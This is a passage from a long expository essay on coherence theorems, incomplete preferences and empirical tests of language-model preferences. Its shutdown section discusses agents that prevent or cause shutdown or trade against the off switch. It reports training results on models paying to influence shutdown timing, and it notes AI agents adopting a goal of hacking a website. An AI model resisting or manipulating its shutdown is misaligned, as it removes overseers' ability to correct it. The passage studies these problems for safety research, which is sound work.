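1. X ≻ Y, because the policy rules out Y.
2. Y ≻ Z, because taking Z goes against the agent's preferences.
3. X ≻ Z, by transitivity.

Both Y and Z are therefore worse than X. An agent that knew the tree and could predict its own choices would have taken X and never reached the choice between Y and Z.

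Thornley says that the proof generalises easily, but in a longer tree the agent has to look at more than one step at a time. Suppose it can take the egg with a dollar, then the album with a dollar, and finally either the plain egg or the plain album. It can pass up the egg with a dollar because the album with a dollar is still to come, and then pass up the album with a dollar because the plain egg is still to come, which it doesn't consider worse than the album with a dollar. But it has then turned down something better than each of the remaining options, so the policy rules out both.

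To avoid this, the agent can plan for the whole tree. Let T be the finite set of outcomes that it can reach from the start, in a tree without chance nodes. Call an outcome m in T *maximal* if there is no t in T with t ≻ m. Strict preference is transitive and nothing is strictly preferred to itself, so T has at least one maximal outcome. The agent picks one and follows the branches that lead to it. Then:

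- It never turns down anything that it prefers to m, so the policy never rules out m.
- No outcome that it can still reach is better than m, so it never acts against a preference.
- It ends up with m, so its strategy isn't dominated.

The argument requires that strict preference be transitive, that the agent know the decision tree, and that it be able to predict its later choices by backward induction. Like Gustafsson, Thornley doesn't blame an agent's preferences for losses that come from ignorance.

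This policy is easier to defend than resolute choice, which may require an agent to act against its preferences. Thornley's agent never has to do this, since it doesn't prefer the scratched egg to the album. Gustafsson could still call the agent irrational for letting its history matter, but a machine loses nothing by following the policy. Chang's pump therefore gives us no reason to predict that capable machines will have complete preferences.

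### Two people order a pizza

Wentworth once believed that an agent could have gaps in its preferences without following dominated strategies. He gave the example of someone who won't trade an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one or vice versa. He and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that this was a mistake. They claim that such an agent can do better by its own preferences if it commits to filling in the gaps.

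They imagine that the two of them, John and David, have to share a pizza and that either can veto a trade. They agree about the best and worst toppings but not about those in between:

| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have preference gaps between anchovy and each of the others. Chang's pump has the same pattern. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni.

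Suppose that half the time John and David have a mushroom pizza and are offered anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, so John averages 1.5 and David averages 2. If they sign a contract beforehand to give up both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5.

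The contract needs adjusting when the offers aren't equally common. Suppose John and David have mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy the rest. David averages 2.5 with the vetoes but only 2.25 if they both give them up, so he won't sign. But he could agree to a contract in which John always gives up his veto and David gives his up with probability 1/3. Mushroom then becomes anchovy a quarter of the time, and anchovy becomes pepperoni another quarter of the time. The overall chance of anchovy stays at 3/4, and pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining 1/4. John's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

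Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent can always find such an improvement if it prefers one option to another and has a gap between a third option and both of them. They show that if an agent's preferences never have this pattern, we can sort the options into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a full ranking of the groups. Numbering the groups in order then gives a utility function. They conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization", and that only complete preferences are stable.

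Thornley replied in the comments that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one choice rule, which he called a "myopic veto rule". An agent that follows this rule refuses any trade that one of its utility functions ranks as worse. If it has A and could swap A for B and then B for A+, it refuses B and never gets A+. An agent that plans ahead can see that A isn't maximal, so it chooses either B or A+.

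Planning solves the pizza problem too. Think of John's and David's utilities as the two functions of a single agent, and return to the case where the offers are equally common. It has four plans:

| Plan | Average for John | Average for David |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both offers | 2 | 2.5 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Refusing both offers scores lower on both functions than accepting both, so the agent rules it out. None of the other three plans dominates another. The agent can choose any of them without first ranking the options it left unranked, so the loss came from the veto rule.

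Wentworth and Lorell saw a related weakness in their argument. Their traders ignore the future whenever they trade, but think about it carefully when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could happen if a designer, evolution or a training process adjusts a short-sighted system's preferences in advance. That is possible, but the same process could instead replace the veto rule with a better choice rule and leave the gaps in the preferences alone. The argument also assumes that John and David expect the same offers, since otherwise they might not find a contract that both like.

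### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen gave a formal version of the reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He wanted a rule that protects agents with gaps from both forcing pumps and losses that their preferences merely permit. He started with Strong Maximality, a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under this rule, the agent eliminates every option that is worse than another, and then every option it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose it prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a gap between X and Z. If it eliminated only options worse than another, it could still pick Z. Strong Maximality also eliminates Z, because Z is exactly as good as Y, and leaves only X.

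Bradley's rule requires preferences to be *Suzumura consistent*, but not transitive. Suzumura consistency means that a chain of weak preferences never leads back to its starting point if any link in it is strict. In the example, Z and X are each at least as good as Y, so no chain leads from Z back up to X to complete a cycle. When there is no uncertainty, Suzumura consistency is enough to protect even a short-sighted agent from forcing pumps.

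For sequences of choices, Petersen adds a condition about the past and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent may follow a plan if the plan passes Bradley's test now and the agent didn't previously prefer another plan that also passes it now. In Chang's pump, the agent with B can keep it or swap it for A−. Both plans look acceptable at the second offer, but the agent keeps B because A was available earlier, which ruled out the plan that leads to A−.

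Petersen proves that agents with this rule never follow dominated plans if they repeatedly pick the best-looking plan and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it. He proves the same for sophisticated agents without that assumption about probability. He also finds that Strong Maximality without the condition about the past doesn't guarantee this for sophisticated agents, because backward induction compares options one node at a time. Resolute agents are the easiest case, since they never carry out a plan that was worse than another at the start.

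Wentworth objected to Thornley that using small decision trees implicitly assumes that many trades will never come up, and that this would matter less in a larger world. Petersen's theorems apply to finite trees of any size, so the agent's protection doesn't depend on the tree being small.

### Whether the gaps survive

An agent could avoid every loss and still gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Petersen calls this *trammelling*, and defines it as what happens when an agent's earlier choices shrink the set of options it may choose from. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows the decision tree. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but it was free to go either way when it set off.

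Trammelling can happen when the tree is larger than the agent thought. Suppose the agent turns down the egg with a dollar and takes the album, and then someone unexpectedly offers to swap the album for the plain egg. The agent has no preference between the two, but it has to keep the album because it turned down something better than the plain egg.

Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but never two from different classes. Petersen proves that at least one option in each class then stays open, however many surprises the agent meets. With three classes, for example, the agent will always be free to choose the best option from any of them. The theorem covers decision trees without chance nodes.

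The egg and the album don't fit this theorem. With the utilities in the table above, the agent prefers the album with $20 to the egg, and can also compare the album with $20 to the plain album. If options fell into classes, all three would be in the same class, and the agent could compare the egg with the plain album. The limit therefore applies only to gaps that no sum of money can close. Money can close many ordinary gaps, though an engineer might be able to design some that it can't.

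Wentworth thought Petersen had defined the problem away. As he understood Petersen's rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at once, before the agent acts.

The pizza plans support him on this point. If the agent weights John's and David's utilities equally, its best plan is to accept both offers, which scores 2.25, while accepting only pepperoni or only anchovy scores 2. Accepting only pepperoni is best if John's weight is more than 2/3, and accepting only anchovy is best if John's weight is less than 1/3. Each undominated plan is therefore best for some ordinary expected-utility maximiser. By the geometry behind Wald's theorem, the same is true of any tree with finitely many plans, as long as the agent has finitely many utility functions and may also choose between plans at random.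 So whatever the agent does in one pass through such a tree, an agent with complete preferences could have done it too.

Petersen answers that we attribute preferences to an agent to predict what it will do in other situations. Suppose an agent may take either A+ or B when the options are A, A+ and B. If we described it as indifferent between A+ and B, we would predict that it always takes B+ when offered A+, B and B+, but it might take A+. No single ranking gives the right set of permissible choices in both cases.

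To prove from its choices that an agent has a gap, we would want to see something like this: it takes the plain egg over the album with a dollar, and the plain album over the egg with a dollar. No complete and transitive ranking allows both choices, because they would imply:

A ≽ B+ ≻ B ≽ A+ ≻ A

But if the agent makes both choices in one tree and keeps what it gets, it ends up with a plain egg and a plain album, when it could have had both plus two dollars. Petersen considers a tree like this, and his rule forbids this combination of choices. The choices that would reveal the gap would also lose the agent money, so an observer would have to compare separate runs to detect it, for instance by restarting the agent with no memory of its earlier choice. One reader of Petersen's post concluded that if a complete agent could have produced all the same behaviour, we might as well build the complete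 agent. That is reasonable if we care only about behaviour in a single run, but not if we want the agent to have no reason to favour A over B.

Thornley's policy also makes the agent's choices depend on its memory. An agent that forgets it ever had the egg can't tell that it should refuse the scratched one. The agent doesn't have to remember every option it turned down, because an option stops mattering once the agent has turned down a better one. But if several copies of a program trade from the same account without sharing records, one can swap the egg for the album and another can swap the album for the scratched egg.

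Because the agent's choices depend on its history, we can also describe it as having complete preferences over pairs of options and histories, ranking "A− after giving up A" below "B after giving up A". Shah's recipe can fit a utility function over histories to any agent, so the fact that we can describe this agent that way is no evidence that it ranks eggs against albums. Whether Thornley's agent is an expected-utility maximiser depends on whether we count the things it ends up with or whole histories as outcomes.

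### Gaps and the off switch

Thornley is interested in gaps because of the *shutdown problem*, which is to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to get when nobody presses the button, and will try to cause it if it prefers what it expects to get when someone does (explained in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). An agent with complete preferences can avoid both only by being exactly indifferent between the two, and a slight improvement to either would end that indifference, whereas a gap can survive such improvements.

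*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025, revised July 2026) proposes the latest version, which is to train agents to have preferences only between *trajectories*, or whole courses of events, of the same length. The agent would care how well it does before a shutdown at a given time, but would have no preference about when the shutdown comes. These gaps in its preferences are the kind that Petersen's limit requires, because no improvement makes trajectories of different lengths comparable.

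Wentworth worries that such an agent could still make a deal with itself, as John and David did. It might cause the button to be pressed when it expects to do unusually well before a shutdown, and prevent this when it expects to do unusually well without one, leaving the overall chance of shutdown unchanged. Petersen agreed that his rule isn't enough to stop the agent from interfering with the button. He said Thornley's proposal has further requirements for this purpose, but he hadn't yet worked out how an agent that satisfied all of them together would behave. Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead, so that obeying a shutdown instruction takes absolute priority over every other task. Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make systems considerably less useful, and doubts that the danger is well enough established to justify that loss of usefulness.

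Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried to train these gaps into language models with a reward that penalises repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. They then tested the models in a new setting, where a model could give something up to influence when it was shut down. An agent with no preference about the timing would have no reason to do this. They report in their summary that training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model.

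## Whether AI systems meet the premises

Cullen and colleagues weakened a preference in two language models by changing how they trained them. Nobody could have worked out from a theorem whether the models had that preference in the first place. Before we can apply a coherence theorem to an AI system, we need some facts about the system. The coherence argument relies on three *bridging premises*:

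- *Preferences.* The system has preferences over some domain, and they guide what it does.
- *Avoidance.* Capability, training or competition removes dominated strategies from its behaviour.
- *Prediction.* Knowing that some utility function represents the system helps us to predict what it will do.

People have argued about these premises for years, and researchers have also begun to test them on language models.

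### Whether incoherence pushes a system to change

Shah's recipe supplies a utility function for any behaviour, so coherence alone rules out no behaviour. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, accepts this but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it, because coherence could make some behaviour much more likely without making any impossible. And even if an observer can find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, the agent may be failing by the standards of its actual preferences.

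Her example is an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants the user to have a gym membership, preferably a good one, and to keep their money, then it has wasted money by its own standards and has a reason to change how it makes decisions.

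Grace thinks such changes could happen in three ways. The system might repair its own preferences, its designers or some selection process might do so, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. She expects a repaired system to resemble the original. If it used to be indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate such as twelve. It is much less likely to start caring strongly about one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste fewer balls, so it will pursue its goals more effectively. She therefore thinks that a pressure towards coherence is also a pressure towards the goal-directed behaviour that worries people.

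The red balls also show why it is hard to say where the pressure leads. Being indifferent over a range of prices looks like a preferential gap. If the system sells a red ball for ten blue ones and later buys it back for fifteen, it loses five blue balls. It could prevent this by fixing the price at twelve, which would make its preferences complete. It could also prevent the loss by following Thornley's policy of refusing to buy a ball back for more than it sold it for, which would keep the range and leave its preferences incomplete. One reader of Grace's essay similarly argued that a creature might install a simple hack against one money pump and then feel less pressure to make a more thorough fix.

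Some pressure to change a system's preferences comes from outside the system. A system that values a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days isn't incoherent, so it has no reason of its own to change. But if the system buys a red ball for $15 because it is Tuesday, and its owner would refuse to pay $13 for one, the owner has a reason to change the system.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. It hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, as the popular choices in Allais's puzzle show. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

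### What Ngo and Shah replied

Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected-utility maximiser internally. Grace's argument needs internal preferences that are separate from behaviour, but she suggests that a preference is a tendency to act in ways that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That definition describes behaviour, so Shah's recipe still applies.

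Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they run out. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. They also correspond to something real, since people die if they suffer enough damage. But an engineer trying to build an artificial liver "with the most health points" would learn nothing about cells or tissues from that aim. Another reader answered that a theorem showing that doctors should sort emergency patients as if they had health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help with sorting patients, but he worried about people who use utility functions to think about how to *design* AI systems, which he thinks requires understanding concepts, instincts and desires.

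Shah replied that he was still objecting to arguments that start only from a system's intelligence. He thought the coherence argument works if a system cares about fairly simple things. But he found it plausible that even a superintelligent expert system, a program that only answers questions in its field, might not care about anything. He and Grace largely agreed in the end that coherence might make a weakly goal-directed system strongly goal-directed, though neither knew how powerful the effect was. Coherence doesn't explain why an intelligent system would have goals to begin with.

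That gap is easier to fill now than it was in 2021, because developers deliberately build AI systems that act. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, argues that describing such systems in terms of goals is increasingly useful. In July 2026, for instance, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. They got this goal from another AI agent rather than a person. Agents like these meet Shah's condition in the ordinary sense that they try to bring something about. But an agent can adopt another agent's goal for a single job without having a stable ranking of outcomes, let alone of lotteries over them.

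### Why training might remove dominated behaviour, and why it might not

Levine gives two reasons to expect maximisers. Competition should eliminate agents that pay to trade in circles. And reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, so it already contains an objective.

*Agency and Coherence*, an informal essay, illustrates the competition with an imagined population of creatures that copy themselves, each with a random set of reflexes for turning one situation into another. Some will cycle through the same situations, and others will take wasteful routes. Those that never undo their own work will reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. The essay also quotes Yudkowsky on training. If a system trades five apples for two oranges on Monday and trades the oranges for four apples on Tuesday, training it not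 to do this makes its habits a little more consistent. Yudkowsky thinks enough small corrections like this add up to an imperfect version of utility maximisation, even if no part of the system checks its behaviour as a whole.

The philosopher Adam Bales has made the most detailed case against relying on money pumps to show that AI systems will satisfy the axioms. Like Gustafsson, he notes that nobody has a true money pump for continuity. A machine that assigned infinite badness to the suffering of infinitely many people would violate continuity, but it wouldn't necessarily be easy to exploit. If a swindler offered to prevent infinite suffering for £100, the machine would have to weigh the offer against other uses of the £100, given that the swindler is probably lying. Bales suggests either dropping continuity or treating it as a simplification. He accepts money pumps for the other three axioms.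 This concedes more than he needs to about completeness, because Chang's pump shows only that an agent may take a loss, not that it must.

His main target is the avoidance premise. He expects the effort that goes into AI systems to make them less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but he doubts that it will make them immune. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote. Suppose the three members of a board have these rankings, from best to worst:

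| Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Z | X | Y |
| X | Y | Z |
| Y | Z | X |

A majority of the board prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X, so the board's preferences form a cycle even though no member's do. Either such cycles do companies very little harm, or the advantages of voting outweigh the harm.

Bales thinks immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it looks. To run a money pump, someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. An immune agent can still lose its money to fraud, threats or a better-informed investor. This is a good reply to arguments that assume a world full of clever traders, but an agent can also waste resources when nobody is trying to exploit it, like the bird in Omohundro's example that wore itself out against a car bumper. *Agency and Coherence* points out that a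 lifeless environment exploits an agent's weaknesses only by chance, whereas other agents may look for weaknesses to exploit.

Immunity also has drawbacks. The effort spent on it could have gone into something else, such as a better understanding of the stock market. Another drawback arises if the system is choosing what its successor will be like. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these. If the successor prefers A to C, it will be willing to pay to replace C with A, which the original system considers a change for the worse. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to repair this sort of weakness as soon as it found one, but Bales's argument gives the machine a reason to hesitate.

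Computation may be the largest obstacle. Levine considers it a serious drawback of the classical picture that agents have to update their beliefs perfectly and search an exponentially large set of possible futures. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. Even an agent that only acts *as if* it had done the calculation needs some way to get the right answers. An agent can make the problem manageable by describing the world more coarsely, but then it will miss details that matter.

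A comment on *Agency and Coherence* shows how a faster, slightly incoherent agent could beat a perfectly coherent one. Suppose the coherent agent takes one unit of time per step, while its rival takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. In a race of 68 steps, the rival has a chance of 0.99⁶⁸, or just over 50%, of making no mistakes and finishing first. In longer races the coherent agent wins more often.

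Levine describes an alternative from neuroscience, in which an agent keeps its beliefs simple enough to handle and picks the best approximation it can. Its goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. If it only tried to make its observations fit that distribution, it would be maximising the expected value of a utility function. But it also values information for its own sake, which takes less computation than working out in advance what the information will be useful for.

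Bales concludes that training will probably push AI systems towards approximate coherence, mostly in situations that they meet often and that carry a real risk of exploitation. This forecast is reasonable, but it is much weaker than step 2 of the coherence argument, which covers situations the system never meets.

Wentworth conceded that no classic theorem begins with a "powerful agent", and he thinks somebody first has to define the phrase mathematically. The best approach he knows of measures power by how far a system pushes the world into a small set of states. He equates optimising the world, in this sense, with maximising a utility function. But that result doesn't involve an agent, so he regards it as one piece of a theorem that nobody has proved yet.

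### What a utility function would tell us

Bales says that, because of Shah's recipe, knowing that some utility function represented a future AI system would tell us nothing about its behaviour unless we also knew something about the function. We might learn about the function from today's training methods, or argue that successful agents tend to have simple goals. But if we knew the system's goals, that might be more useful than knowing that it maximises expected utility. Bales recommends using several kinds of model side by side, including game theory and informal ideas about goals.

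An agent's goals are harder to infer because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. In an example based on one of Levine's, a drone sets a pizza down on a motorway. Its goal may be to cause an accident, or its map may label the motorway as the customer's address. Levine notes that without further assumptions we can't recover both an agent's goals and its beliefs from its behaviour, even in principle. We also can't simply infer the goals from the training reward, since a trained system often pursues something else when its circumstances change.

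### Decisive answers and complete preferences

Tests on language models are usually questionnaires. Researchers describe two options, label them A and B, and tell the model to reply with one letter. Since a model's answers are partly random, the researchers record how likely it is to choose each option.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this method on 23 models. Their domain was 500 short descriptions of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They took a sample of the 124,750 possible pairs, put each sampled pair to the model in both orders, and combined the answers.

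Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive the models were as a stand-in for completeness. A model that picks one option over another 95% of the time, regardless of which is listed first, is more decisive than one that picks it 55% of the time. Larger models were more decisive on average, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a form of emerging completeness.

Decisiveness and completeness are different properties, though. An agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences but isn't decisive about anything. A model with a preferential gap still has to reply with a letter, so it will look decisive if it has a habit for such cases, like favouring whichever option mentions people, and indifferent if it answers at random.

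Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution. An outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the utility of x has an average of 1, the utility of y has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. These fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately.

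A good fit still doesn't rule out gaps, because a large variance can imitate one. Take the agent that couldn't rank a Fabergé egg against its wedding album, and give it these made-up values:

| | Average utility | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0 | 0.01 |
| Egg and $1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Album | 0.25 | 25 |

The formula implies that the agent takes the egg with the dollar over the plain egg more than 99.9% of the time, but that adding the dollar only raises how often it takes the egg over the album from 48% to 52%. An agent with a gap would show the same pattern. Anyone who looked only at the averages would see a complete ranking. To look for gaps, researchers would have to add the dollar, or some other small improvement, to one option in the pairs where the model seems undecided.

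Buchanan and Foster (2026) use "completeness" in yet another sense in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Their completeness index is the probability that the model's reply is one of the letters offered. Ten of the twelve scored above 0.96, and Llama 3.1 (70B) scored lowest at 0.758. The index measures how well a model follows the required format, so a model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score without comparing the portfolios.

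Each model also chose between two identical portfolios, each labelled with a letter. Scores ranged from 0 for a model that always chose the same letter to 1 for a model that chose each letter half the time. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000. These models gave firm answers when there was nothing to prefer, so a firm answer to a single question is weak evidence of a preference.

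### Cycles and the order of the options

To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues estimated how likely a model's preferences among sets of three outcomes were to form a cycle. A model that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, four models never produced a cycle among the portfolios, and the worst, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857 out of 1.

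Moral questions gave less tidy results. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, showed five models pairs of wrongdoings and asked which was morally worse. The wrongdoings violated seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and not harming people physically. The researchers used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave them twelve sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They applied three tests to each set:

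- *A single ranking.* The model must follow one order of the seven principles at least half the time in every pair. 36 of the 60 sets passed.
- *A firm ranking.* The model must follow that order at least 90% of the time in every pair. 8 sets passed, and GPT-5.2 produced six of them.
- *A mixture of rankings.* The model's choices must look as if it picks a transitive ranking at random each time. 13 sets passed.

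A pass rate of 60% can be compatible with a cycle rate below 1% because the two figures measure different things. Seven principles form 35 groups of three, and a single cycle is enough to fail the whole set. If each group had an independent 1.5% chance of forming a cycle, only about 59% of sets would contain none. The groups overlap, so this is only a rough comparison. If every pairwise choice had been a coin toss, fewer than one set in 400 would have passed.

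The order of the options is a bigger problem. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order in the same dilemmas changed the model's ranking or the cycles in its answers in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other. Changes between levels of severity are easier to defend, because a mild betrayal and a grave one are different outcomes, but no sensible way of dividing outcomes would make a betrayal worse when it is listed first.

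Averaging a model's answers can hide inconsistencies in them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. So a model's averaged answers may describe an orderly set of values that the model never follows.

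Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for position before they tested for cycles. These adjustments make sense if the aim is to measure a model's preferences between the portfolios. But in a real transaction somebody has to list the options in one order, and the model chooses from that list.

Suppose a model's corrected preferences are transitive. On the scale of log-odds, it prefers x to y by 1, y to z by 1 and x to z by 2, but it also adds 3 to whatever comes first. It holds x, and a trader charges a small fee for each swap:

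1. The trader offers z and lists it before x. The model favours z by 3 − 2 = 1, so it swaps about 73% of the time.
2. The trader offers y and lists it before z. The model favours y by 3 + 1 = 4, so it swaps about 98% of the time.
3. The trader offers x and lists it before y. The model again favours the swap by 4.

If we ignore the effect of the fees on its choices, the model has about a 70% chance of making all three swaps, which would leave it with x again after paying three fees. Buchanan and Foster correctly say that the bias has no economic consequence when the portfolios are identical, but it can matter whenever it is larger than the difference in value between the options.

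In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran their own tests of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence on several families of models. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, and the researchers conclude that models without this step often fail even basic requirements of rationality. Both Wasson's team and Buchanan and Foster tested models without it, so their results may understate what the same companies' reasoning models can do. Some questions in *Sparks of Rationality* gave the model a clear goal, and a high score on those may show that it can follow instructions consistently rather than that it has preferences of its own.

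### Gambles

The strongest evidence for expected utility in particular comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They fitted a utility to each lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, as they did for ordinary outcomes, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible results. The difference shrank as models got larger, even when the model had to supply the odds itself. In one such case, the lottery was a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, and the possible results were victories by individual candidates.

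This is a real test because the method Mazeika and colleagues used does not guarantee that the numbers will match. They built their utility scale from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern build theirs from an agent's choices between gambles. The agreement is only approximate, though, and the model only reads about the gambles and never faces their outcomes.

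Buchanan and Foster fitted a formula for the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

The number β, which measures dislike of risk, was positive for all twelve models, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. The size of β can change which portfolio a model should take. For example, one portfolio might have a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, and another a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 20%. With Qwen 3 (8B)'s β of 0.0031, the formula gives the first a value of 8.8 and the second 6.6, so the model should take the riskier portfolio. With Ministral 3's β of 0.0114, the values are 0.1 and 2.7, so that model should take the safer one. The formula fitted some models much better than others, explaining 98% of the variation in Gemma 4's scores but fitting Claude 4.6 Sonnet's choices far more loosely.

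Some of their other indices have familiar names but don't test von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. "Independence of irrelevant alternatives" means that adding a clearly worse third portfolio shouldn't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. The independence axiom is about mixtures of lotteries, which these menus don't contain. Scores on this index ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. In a single comparison, a score of 0.920 means that the third portfolio changed the odds by about 17%, and 0.122 means that it changed them by a factor of about 15. Their "continuity" index, on which every model scored 1, checks whether a gradually improving portfolio passes through a point where the model is equally likely to choose it or a fixed alternative.

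Every model also scored 1 on "monotonicity", which is the closest these studies come to measuring the avoidance premise. Monotonicity requires the model to prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that is worse on both. But as Buchanan and Foster acknowledge, an agent that enjoys risk could reasonably choose the riskier portfolio. A single choice also does not show whether a model avoids dominated strategies over a series of choices.

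When Tak and colleagues let the small model Qwen3-4B reason before answering, it maximized expected money almost exactly, switching from the safe option to the gamble close to the point where the gamble's expected payoff overtook the safe sum. But it strongly preferred gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown ones. This preference conflicts with Savage's postulates if it persists when the winning and losing events are swapped, because the two events can't both be less likely than a fair coin landing heads.

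The model's attitude to risk also depended on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told it to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. When they told it to be angry, it took gambles with a lower expected payoff than the safe option. These instructions reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly. So a model can be fairly coherent under each prompt without keeping the same preferences across prompts.

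### From answers to actions

All these figures come from questionnaires. To test whether the fitted utilities predict anything else, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a museum. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This gives the prediction premise some support, but the evidence is still only the model's description of what it would do.

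Another of their results suggests that coherent answers today needn't lead to coherent behaviour over time. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. The larger the model, the better its answers fitted *hyperbolic* discounting, in which the value of money falls quickly over the first months of waiting and more slowly after that. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.1n if it has to wait n months:

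- It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which it values at $982.
- It prefers $1,080 in 25 months to $1,000 in 24 months, because it values them at $309 and $294.

If it still discounts the same way two years from now, its preference will reverse. It would pay a cent today to swap the $1,000 for the later $1,080, and another cent in two years to swap back. It would then have the original $1,000, less two cents. Its preferences at each moment could satisfy all four axioms, so a questionnaire answered in one sitting might not reveal any problem. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test whether models make these swaps.

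To find out, researchers would have to follow an agent through a long task in which it spends a budget, gets unexpected offers and can look back at what it has turned down. They could then check whether it could have ended up with more of everything it was trying to get. Progress on long tasks is usually measured by how long the tasks an AI system can complete would take a skilled person. Levine reports that by May 2026, AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take such a person around sixteen hours. This measure doesn't answer the question, because an agent can waste a great deal of work and still finish the task.

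Developers may also be able to choose how coherent their systems are. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two attitudes to risk, one nearly neutral and one more cautious, and the model's choices closely matched each target. In 2026, Andrews proposed training systems to comply with the axioms themselves. If that works, a system might have complete preferences because its developers wanted it to, whether or not incomplete ones would have left it worse off. Thornley wants developers to do the opposite and train systems to have gaps in their preferences and keep them.

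## How to state a coherence claim in full

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, a field with its own informal claim about goals. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Like the coherence argument, this can't be checked until someone defines what a goal is and how the rewards add up. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues defined both and proved exactly when the hypothesis holds.

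### The reward hypothesis with its assumptions written out

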